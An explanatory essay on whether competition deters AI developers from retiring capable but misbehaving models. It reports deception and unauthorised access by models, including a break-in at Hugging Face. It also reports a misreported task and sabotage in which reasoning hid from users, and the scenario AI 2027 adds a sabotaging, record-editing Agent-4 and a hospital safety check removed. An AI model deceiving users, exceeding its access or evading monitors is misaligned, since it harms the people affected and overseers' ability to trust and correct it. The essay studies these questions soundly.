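# Competition between AI developers and their willingness to retire capable models that misbehave

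## What it means to retire or restrict a model, and what a developer loses by it

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A developer sometimes finds that a capable model also tends to act against what the company or its customers want. For example, the model may deceive users about what it has done, or use accounts and files without permission. The developer can withdraw the model, restrict it, repair it or keep selling it. Because rivals sell similar models, a developer that gives up a good one may lose some business to them, and people disagree about how much this risk weakens developers' willingness to act.

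The disagreement matters because of a common reassurance about power-seeking AI, meaning AI that tries to gain resources or influence beyond what its task requires. The reassurance is that people will weed out systems that behave this way. Hardly anyone doubts that a company would drop a deceitful model that was also useless, but the reassurance assumes that developers will also give up models that work well.

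### From training to release

Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI first trains and tests the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet connection. Staff then use it outside the sandbox for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Outside customers get it only after that. Before each move the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient. For its most advanced models it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

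At OpenAI, the leaders who answer for revenue also have the final say on whether to hold a model back. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A developer can withdraw a model from the public and still use it internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. They reasoned that AI researchers are such a company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do part of their job helps to build the next model, and the leading company gets further ahead. A developer that withdrew a model from the market could therefore keep the use it values most.

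Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a developer kept using a withdrawn model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny often pushes a company to fix problems that become visible after a release, whereas internal use doesn't expose problems to the public in this way. A product's disappearance from the market is therefore poor evidence that the developer has stopped using it.

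### Misbehaviour and dangerous capability

Developers hold models back for misbehaviour, which concerns what a model tends to do, and for dangerous capability, which concerns what it could do on its own or in the hands of a criminal. News reports tend to confuse the two reasons. A model that can break into well-defended computer networks is dangerous even if it never does anything it wasn't asked to do, and a far weaker model can misbehave by lying about whether it ran a test.

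Capability is the easier of the two to measure, since a tester can set a hard task and see whether the model completes it. For tendencies, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to draw out bad behaviour. One difficulty with the fixed tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably facing a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work, so a clean result is weaker evidence about tendencies than a failed hacking task is about capability. (Even there a model could fail on purpose.)

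OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 largely because of the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it had expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability may not go on sale until the developer has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" one also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the developer plans to release it. By contrast, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1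 Astra that September because of misbehaviour, as Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

Capability and misbehaviour can also prompt a developer to act at the same time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra's capability and an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI added that deception and unauthorised access become more serious risks as capabilities grow.

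A developer can often restrict a dangerous capability and still sell the rest of the model, by filtering certain outputs or giving only vetted customers the full version. But if a model tends to deceive, every customer gets a model with that tendency. So a company that delays a model over its hacking skills has shown that it will wait for safeguards, but not that it will give up a profitable model because of how the model behaves.

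### Seven responses

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a toolbox, modeled on incident response in cybersecurity, for developers who discover a danger after release. The tools range from blocking individual users to destroying the model. Including steps that a developer can take before release or without changing anyone's access, there are seven options, ordered roughly from the smallest loss to the developer to the largest.

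1. Publish the finding and ship. The developer describes the problem in the system card and releases the model anyway, perhaps with extra monitoring. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. The system card reports that the model's monitorability (how well people or other programs can detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning and actions) had fallen compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had added monitoring wherever outside customers let the model use tools. Monitoring costs something too. For its own research systems, OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work consumes.

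2. Add instructions. The developer writes standing orders that the model receives along with every request, for example to list each step it failed to complete. This is quick, and it leaves the underlying tendency where it was.

3. Retrain. The developer trains the model further so that honesty earns a reward and overstepping a penalty. It pays in computing power and in time, and if the model is already on sale, customers normally go on using the unrepaired version meanwhile.

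4. Restrict. The model stays in use with fewer users, functions or permissions. O'Brien and colleagues mention caps on the number of requests, filters on outputs, bans on high-stakes applications, and limits on the model's freedom to set its own sub-goals or operate other software. The last two sorts of limit bear most directly on a model that exceeds its authority, and they also remove much of what customers pay for in a model that works unsupervised.

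5. Roll back. The developer replaces the released version with the earlier one. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. In one of the invented scenarios in *Deployment corrections*, a model secretly takes computing power from other customers' sessions, and its developer declines to bring back any older model until it knows whether the older ones would do the same.

6. Cancel. The developer decides before release that a finished model will not go out. It forgoes the income it expected, but no customer has yet come to depend on the model, and internal use can continue.

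7. Retire. The developer stops offering the model and stops using it. O'Brien and colleagues separate removal from the market from decommissioning, which can include destroying the data and systems associated with the model. Only a step of the second kind reliably ends internal use.

This order is only approximate, because a developer may well lose less by cancelling a model that nobody has used than by rolling back one that thousands of businesses have built products on. A central worry for O'Brien and colleagues is that companies will become less willing to withdraw models once other firms have built on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because of fabrications, but neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it.

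Routine replacement is different from all seven. Developers regularly switch off old models because their customers have moved to better ones, and they lose very little by it. A count of discontinued models would therefore be a very poor measure of developers' willingness to act on misbehaviour. The informative cases are those where the developer would have kept selling the model, or would have released it, if it had behaved well.

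Restricting, rolling back or retiring a model also requires the developer to still control access to it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. When OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025, its research head Aidan Clark gave this reason, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." For models that developers still control, a US bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend them, according to material from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, though a company might still not want to use that ability.

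### What withdrawal costs, and a simple decision rule

A shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and O'Brien and colleagues trace most of the developer's losses to this. The developer's reputation suffers. It loses profit while the service is down, and some customers move to a competitor, either because they no longer trust the developer or because the competitor's service is running. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not reserve the right to withdraw a model. Falling back to an earlier model, explaining the decision openly and giving refunds all reduce the harm, but a cautious firm still bears losses while a less cautious one may gain its customers.

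A rule of thumb shows how the costs interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it supposes a developer that looks only at its own finances. The developer withdraws a model when

(its share of the expected damage) + (cost to its reputation) > (monthly profit × months until a substitute is ready) + (lasting loss of customers to rivals)

The left side is what the developer loses by keeping the model in service. Expected damage is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over everyone affected, and the developer's share is the part it bears through lawsuits, fines and compensation. The reputational cost is the trust it would lose by leaving a misbehaving model in service. The right side is what the developer loses by withdrawing the model.

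Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month, and keeping it would cause an expected $10 billion in damage, of which the developer would bear a tenth, or $1 billion. With a further $1.5 billion in reputational cost, keeping the model would cost the developer $2.5 billion.

| Situation | Cost of keeping ($ billion) | Cost of withdrawing ($ billion) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute two months away, no rival | 2.5 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Withdraw |
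| Substitute two months away, rivals would take $3 billion | 2.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Keep |
| Successor two weeks away, rivals would take $0.5 billion | 2.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Withdraw |

The model and its faults are identical in all three rows. In the middle row, the developer accepts $10 billion of expected damage to save itself $5 billion, $3 billion of which is business it would otherwise have lost to other companies. This is worthwhile for the developer because other people bear nine tenths of the damage. If the developer bore more than 35%, it would withdraw the model even in this case. A lasting loss much smaller than $3 billion can also make the developer keep the model, since anything above $0.5 billion is enough when a substitute is two months away.

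Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, or about $0.65 billion a month for the whole company. The figure of $1 billion a month from one model therefore looks high, although cash flow is not the same as profit. At $0.65 billion the three choices come out the same. The expected damage is much harder to estimate, and a developer that wanted to keep its model could easily convince itself of a lower number.

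The rule also assumes $10 billion in damage whether the substitute is two months or two weeks away, though a shorter wait would presumably leave less time for harm. If damage built up evenly, two weeks would bring a quarter of it, the cost of keeping the model would fall to $1.75 billion, and the developer in the last row would still withdraw. Rolling back to an earlier version would make withdrawal less costly. If that version could earn $0.7 billion a month, two months without the new one would cost $0.6 billion instead of $2 billion, and fewer customers would have reason to leave.

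The rule leaves out internal use. A developer that takes a model off the market but lets its own researchers keep it loses sales but keeps the model's help with research. Full retirement means losing both, which is more than the right-hand side shows. The extra loss could be large. OpenAI wrote that tightening security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", even though it meant to resume that work.

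Finally, competition affects more than one term in the rule. It increases the lasting loss of customers from retiring a model, which favours keeping it. It may also shorten the wait for a successor. According to Gangwar, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna within a single month. Competition may also increase the reputational damage from keeping a bad model, since customers who lose trust in one company can switch to another. The net effect depends on the sizes of these terms, which the rule doesn't provide.

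## The view that competition keeps misbehaving models in use

Several writers on AI risk think competition makes developers more likely to keep using a misbehaving model, at least when the model is among the most capable. They worry about a model that works very well, rarely misbehaves, and belongs to a company with rivals close behind.

### How a power-seeking model can still be attractive

The most detailed version of the argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Carlsmith put the probability of all six being true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The premise that matters most here is that it will be much harder to build powerful systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes would but still look good enough to deploy.

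Carlsmith accepts much of the common argument that misbehaving models are bad for business. He expects engineers who can't give house-cleaning robots the right goals to struggle to make a profitable robot, and he doesn't expect to see lots of robots killing people's cats. He also points out that safety failures are expensive, citing an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

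When a model passes its tests, the developer still has to judge how likely it is to seek power once it is in use, and weigh what the company would gain and lose if it did. The developer can easily underestimate that likelihood, because testers may not look very hard, real use brings situations that the tests left out, and a model that is trying to get deployed has a reason to behave well until it is. Even a developer that suspects the model will seek power may decide to deploy it, because the company can earn money from it long before anything goes wrong, and managers may expect the trouble to be small or think they can contain it.

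Carlsmith illustrates the pressure to keep using such models with a thought experiment about chimpanzees. Scientists breed chimps far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows that the chimps don't care about being helpful and would take power for themselves if they had a good enough opportunity. Carlsmith expects that if a pandemic started, there would still be strong pressure to use the chimps, and people who refused would lose elections and fall behind their business rivals.

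Competition is only one of the forces in his account. Another is that outsiders would bear much of the harm, as they do with carbon emissions. A monopolist would also be tempted to run risks that fall on others, and could be just as wrong about its model. Rivals add time pressure. A company that would do the safety work if its position were secure may cut it short to spend the time making its models more capable. Its competitors then have a reason to cut theirs, which puts more pressure on the first company, until each must accept more risk or drop out.

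Carlsmith presents this loop as a possibility. He points out that drug companies also gain from being first but have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts have raised the minimum standard. He also warns against equating game-theoretical models with political reality.

### The least cautious developer

Developers also differ in how much risk they will accept. Carlsmith expects that more and more of them will be able to build dangerous systems, and that even if most are careful, some will be overconfident, or greedier, or out of reach of the rules that bind the others. A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that six developers each have a capable model with the same fault, and that each independently has a 20% chance of keeping it in use. The chance that all six give it up is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 26%.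 The chance that at least one keeps it is therefore

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

To get that figure below 10%, each developer would have to be more than 98% likely to give the model up.

The decisions would not be fully independent. The developers read the same research and answer to some of the same governments, and a fault that is easy to demonstrate in one model is probably easy to demonstrate in the others. The table keeps each developer's average chance at 20% and changes only how strongly the decisions are correlated.

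| How the decisions hang together | At least one keeps the model | All six keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 74% | under 0.01% |
| Evidence equally likely to be strong (5% chance each) or weak (35% each) | 59% | about 0.1% |
| All six always decide alike | 20% | 20% |

When developers' judgements are correlated, it is less likely that only one of them keeps the model and more likely that they all keep it at once. This makes a shared misjudgement dangerous, such as one caused by a popular test that misses the fault.

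Competition also correlates the companies' decisions, since one company keeping its model makes it harder for the next to give one up. If the six companies decide in turn, and each one's chance of keeping its model doubles to 40% once any earlier company has kept one, the chance that at least one does so is still 74%, because the increase applies only after the first company has kept its model. But the average number of companies that keep their models rises from 1.2 to about 1.7.

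The significance of the 74% figure depends on the kind of harm. If a single model could escape human control and do enormous damage, it is enough for one company to keep its model. If the damage grows with the number of users, a small company that keeps its model while five large ones retire theirs does much less damage. The calculation also assumes that all six companies have such a model, but at the front of the field perhaps only one or two would.

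The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks extends the argument beyond individual decisions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition selects among companies as well as among AI systems. He expects companies to rely more and more on AI to keep up, and those that use it best to dominate the market. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and his colleagues explain the reasoning using three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions are easy to apply to developers. They differ in caution, they carry their habits over from one model to the next, and the faster-growing ones come to supply more of the world's AI.

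Competition can keep misbehaving models in use even if no executive gives in to pressure, because the cautious ones lose influence each year. Hendrycks thinks that this process favours some unpleasant traits. He gives the example of a business that can deceive regulators without getting caught, which has an edge over one that refuses to cheat on principle. He expects that the most successful AI systems would similarly be those able to deceive people and seek power.

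But selection of this sort may be too slow to matter much. If two companies start at equal size, and the careful one grows by 50% a year while the careless one grows by 70%, the careless company has about 65% of their combined business after five years. That is a real shift, but the careful company is still in business, and five years is a long time in this industry. With only a handful of large developers, luck and money could easily outweigh any effect of caution. Responsible companies may also be better at attracting talent and resources, as Carlsmith mentions. Hendrycks's own example depends on the cheat not getting caught. Where regulators or customers do catch cheats, the same process would favour honest companies.

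### Would clear evidence change the decision?

One might hope that catching a model in the act would settle matters. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, made this the title of a post in August 2024: *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*

Carlsmith had already given reasons to doubt that early incidents would be enough. Knowing about a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. For example, a developer that penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. He also found it plausible that at some point nearly every careful developer would know that certain models were prone to seek power, and that people would keep using them anyway. Some would think the risk was small, others would accept it for profit or advantage, and both groups would put pressure on the rest.

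*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes such a decision. By September 2027 in the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies do the company's research, making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind.

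Agent-4 is secretly working against its developer, OpenBrain, but the evidence is inconclusive. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when an older model adds random noise to them, as if they had been working to sabotage it. Detectors that monitor the model's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. But the detectors are prone to false alarms, and each oddity has a possible innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back its predecessor, Agent-3, and use it to design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they worry that a pause would let China take the lead.

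Then a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the decision passes to an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that everything is moving too fast, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it could end in an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still only two months behind. They add that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or quickly negotiate a treaty, and neither looks likely. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, offers a compromise: extra safety training and better monitoring, with work continuing at almost full speed.

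*AI 2027* has two endings. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Even then, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 before retiring it. It cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models only after this produces much stronger evidence. The replacement speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. The US President then forces the five trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain so that it can stay ahead.

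In the race ending, OpenBrain continues development and builds Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's interests. China's leader, frightened by his safety experts' warnings, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. Officials come to trust and depend on Agent-5. In 2030 its successor, a supposedly neutral system that America and China have adopted together, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

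The invented vote shows how people close to the industry expect the arguments to run, though it isn't evidence of how a real vote would go. One author had worked at OpenAI, and the group had held about 25 tabletop exercises. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible course of events. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and they recommend neither. In a November 2025 note, they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such systems when they published, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

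AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario on the group's blog, changes parts of the earlier story and puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. One of them, NeuroMorph, sells a model that rewrites a hospital's medication software and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four intensive-care patients die. The model's reasoning records show that it knew about the danger and didn't tell the engineers, and NeuroMorph takes it off the market immediately. In this version, close competition doesn't prevent a withdrawal when there are deaths and a written record, but it has more effect on what NeuroMorph does next. The company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9% and trains a new model. NeuroMorph can't rule out that the misbehaviour has merely become subtler, but it uses the new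 model internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling further ahead.

In the follow-up, the President has Agent-4 shut down after tests suggest it is more likely than not misaligned. By then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the United States falls behind. The group's latest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, avoids putting one company in this position. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, America and China agree on a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the original authors, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the world was "on track for this really scary status quo".

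### Where the argument is weakest

The OpenBrain executives can hesitate because their evidence is circumstantial, but real evidence is sometimes much clearer. The break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to blame on a faulty detector, and OpenAI paused part of its training afterward. The incident also changed minds outside the company. In August 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that before the break-in he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down for its own sake.

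Proponents reply that misbehaviour will be harder to detect in better models. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so incidents could become rarer while the underlying tendency stays the same. In the follow-up scenario, Agent-4 edits its own records before the tests, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned system before it had control. They also worry that apparent success at alignment would make governments and companies complacent. But Carlsmith acknowledges that detection methods can improve too. This part of the argument is more convincing about future systems than about today's models, whose faults developers often find and publish.

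The argument also holds only if a rival is close behind, relative to the time a replacement takes. A company with a six-month lead and a replacement two months away could retire its best model and still be ahead. Defenders can answer that a replacement may take very long if the fault comes from the training method, because the company would have to start again with a different one. A company may also not know how far behind its rivals are, and fear of a close rival can have the same effect as a real one. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against treating the race as unavoidable and reports hearing the opinion that slowing down would be futile. An executive who held that opinion would see little point in retiring a model, whatever the company's lead.

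Finally, the fault has to cost the developer little compared with what the model earns. Many faults drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and a fault that could kill everyone would kill the executives too. Carlsmith responds to this last point that any single deployment may add only slightly to the total danger, and that people have often risked their lives for glory or national strength. The answer is weaker for ordinary commercial faults, and depends a good deal on who gets hurt. The argument fits poorly when a model lies to paying customers about whether it has finished their work, because they can find out and leave. It fits much better when a model serves its customers well and the danger falls on outsiders, or appears only in rare situations that neither the developer nor its customers have met yet.

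## The view that customers and reputation push developers to drop misbehaving models

An accounting firm has no use for an AI model that says the books balance without checking them. To such a buyer, a model that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions is a defective product. Sellers of defective products usually lose customers to sellers of better ones, so competition ought to make developers quicker to drop such a model. A monopolist could keep selling it because its customers would have no other supplier.

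### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop a theoretical version of this view in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, and so may count as natural selection in a minimal sense. But those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and dog breeding meets them too. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or keep them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's conclusion about selfish AI follows only if nobody is directing the process.

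Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI systems currently fit this definition, since people decide which ones to build, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for dominance. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, could be a grave danger.

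They also point out that companies borrow ideas from one another. Animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, but a developer can use a competitor's idea in its next model. The more this happens, the less AI development resembles natural selection. Borrowing also gives us less reason to worry that careful companies will gradually lose out to careless ones, because a careful company can copy whatever made the careless one's model better.

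Boudry and Friederich expect deceitful systems to be at a disadvantage "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal). But other things are not equal when a developer has to decide whether to retire its best model. A farmer would probably get rid of an ordinary dog that bit a visitor, but might keep the best sheepdog in the county if it did the same. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Breeders selected some fighting dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with AI. Their argument shows that people still make the choice, but not what they will choose when the misbehaving model is also the most useful one.

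Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever model might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real motives. They answer that a model would already have to be selfish to want to do this, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, the deceit would also have to build up over many generations without the designers ever managing to select against it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is less help to a developer with a deceptive model, who must decide whether to retire it wherever the deceit came from. They also allow that AI deception could cause a catastrophe in ways that have nothing to do with evolution.

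They also leave aside instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Carlsmith's case for power-seeking AI depends much more on this idea than on evolution. Boudry later addressed it in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), granting that Darwinian selection works as well in software as in living things but saying that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Boudry goes further in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, calling the argument weak and speculative. Readers who find the argument convincing will think that ordinary training could produce a power-seeking model even if breeders were in full control.

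### How misbehaviour costs the developer money

The commercial argument starts from what an unreliable model is worth to a business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model saves a customer $50 of staff time per task, and that each false report of success costs $3,000 to fix. If the model falsely reports success on one task in 100, these reports cost an average of $30 per task, and the customer is still $20 ahead. At two in 100, the customer loses $10 per task. A less capable rival that saves only $40 per task but falsely reports success on one in 200 leaves the customer $25 ahead, so it is the better buy in both cases.

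Customers need time to make comparisons like this, and there is some reason to think they will have it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the building and adoption of applications, and predicts that the large economic effects will take decades. It describes a world in which people and organisations remain in control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. If that is right, many companies will stand between the developer and the final user, and each can reject an unreliable model.

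A reply on LessWrong, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. This matters for the commercial argument because customers can only buy a well-behaved model if somebody knows how to make one. Slow adoption by outside companies also doesn't delay developers' internal use of their models.

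A developer sells all its models under the same name, so a scandal over one model can cost it more than that model's income. If a model brings in a fifth of the company's revenue, a scandal that cuts its other revenue by a quarter costs as much as withdrawing the model would have.

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a precedent. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, so they publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly, and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although early critics predicted that competition between providers would erode safety standards.

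These industries are encouraging cases, but customers were not the only source of pressure on them. Boudry and Friederich give regulation part of the credit for safer flying, and their conclusion depends on conditions such as consumer demand for safety, strict rules and liability laws. Pan Am's losses came partly through the courts. A plane crash is also much harder to hide than a false line in a model's report, which may go unread.

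Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose model has so many uses that regulators would struggle to list the dangers in advance. Engineers also understand planes and reactors far better than they understand how AI models work. Boudry and Friederich respond to the second point by noting that farmers improved their crops long before anyone knew about DNA, so people can select without understanding the mechanism. But they mention that new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. Like plant breeders, AI developers who select for easily observed traits can also get traits they did not select for.

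The last commercial mechanism is fast replacement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, describes Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as the most capable public model by a healthy margin when it came out. Fable 5.1 was already on sale when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and by 11 November 2026 Mowshowitz was reviewing Fable 5.1's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Under the decision rule given earlier, a developer loses less by retiring a model when a substitute will arrive this soon.

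Fast replacement also makes it easy for the developer to avoid deciding whether to retire a faulty model. The developer can keep selling the model for a few more weeks while customers move to the new one, and never say that the old one needed to be retired. The new model may well have the same fault if the developer trained it in much the same way.

### Alignment as a selling point

Developers do seem to think that customers care about how models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, calls it the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, and tells customers that they can delegate work with more confidence in its judgement. It prints alignment scores alongside the scores for coding and mathematics. One test used computer tasks that OpenAI had chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and compared Astra with models from Anthropic:

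| Model | Score on OpenAI's computer-use safety test (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |

In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" to date in the model's system card, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*. In the same card, it rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. A better-aligned model can pose more risk if it is also more capable, because it can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

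This is decent evidence about what developers believe, but weaker evidence about what customers do. OpenAI designed and ran the test, which is the only one in its alignment table with scores for Anthropic's models. The customers quoted in the announcement mostly praise Astra's quality and efficiency. The closest any of them comes to mentioning honesty is a comment from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, that Astra picks out assumptions without enough support. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so the extra caution has a drawback for customers. Figures on customers who left a supplier because its model misbehaved would be much better evidence, but the announcement has none.

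A developer can advertise good behaviour without retiring the model that behaved worse. OpenAI built a test around the Hugging Face break-in, giving models hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI presented the result as a reason to buy Astra, but in a footnote to the same announcement it described Sol as available to customers. The safeguards may have made it reasonable to keep offering Sol. Still, competition gave OpenAI a reason to build and promote a better-behaved model, but not necessarily a reason to withdraw the old one.

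### Faults that customers like or never notice

The main objection to the commercial argument is that customers penalize only the faults they notice and dislike. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that nothing in the way people select AI would give it a desire for power, but argues that selecting AI for usefulness tends to make it sycophantic. Users liked the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance. If customers do the selecting, they may favor a fault like this one, and a developer that corrects it could lose business. A customer who wants a program fixed by Friday may also be happy with a model that ignored a restriction to get it done.

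Other faults are hard to see, even for people who are looking for them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) described running Anthropic's new model through tasks that tempt a model to cheat. It cheated in almost none of them. In some of the few cases the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. In fact, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code in a way that mattered to what the code did. A paying customer would have had less reason to check the model's account.

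The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined cases in which a model had already reasoned about sabotage and was carrying on with it. In 65% of these cases, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match how it presented the work to the user, compared with 5–8% for the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI was uncertain about the cause. The situations were artificial, so the figure doesn't show how often customers encounter similar behavior, but a customer who did would probably see only the harmless-looking account.

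If customers can't see a fault, the developer has to find it by testing. How much this helps depends on the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a fifth of candidate models have a hidden fault, so that 200 out of 1,000 are faulty and 800 are sound. A test catches 70% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and developers drop every model it flags. The test misses 60 faulty models and passes 720 sound ones, and the faulty share of those that remain is

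60 / (60 + 720) ≈ 7.7%

Suppose evaluation awareness cuts the catch rate to 30%, because some faulty models behave better when they recognise a test. The test then misses 140 faulty models, and the share rises to 140 / 860, or about 16%.

| Testing | Faulty models remaining | Sound models remaining | Faulty share of those remaining | Sound share of those dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% | – |
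| Catches 70% of faults | 60 | 720 | 8% | 36% |
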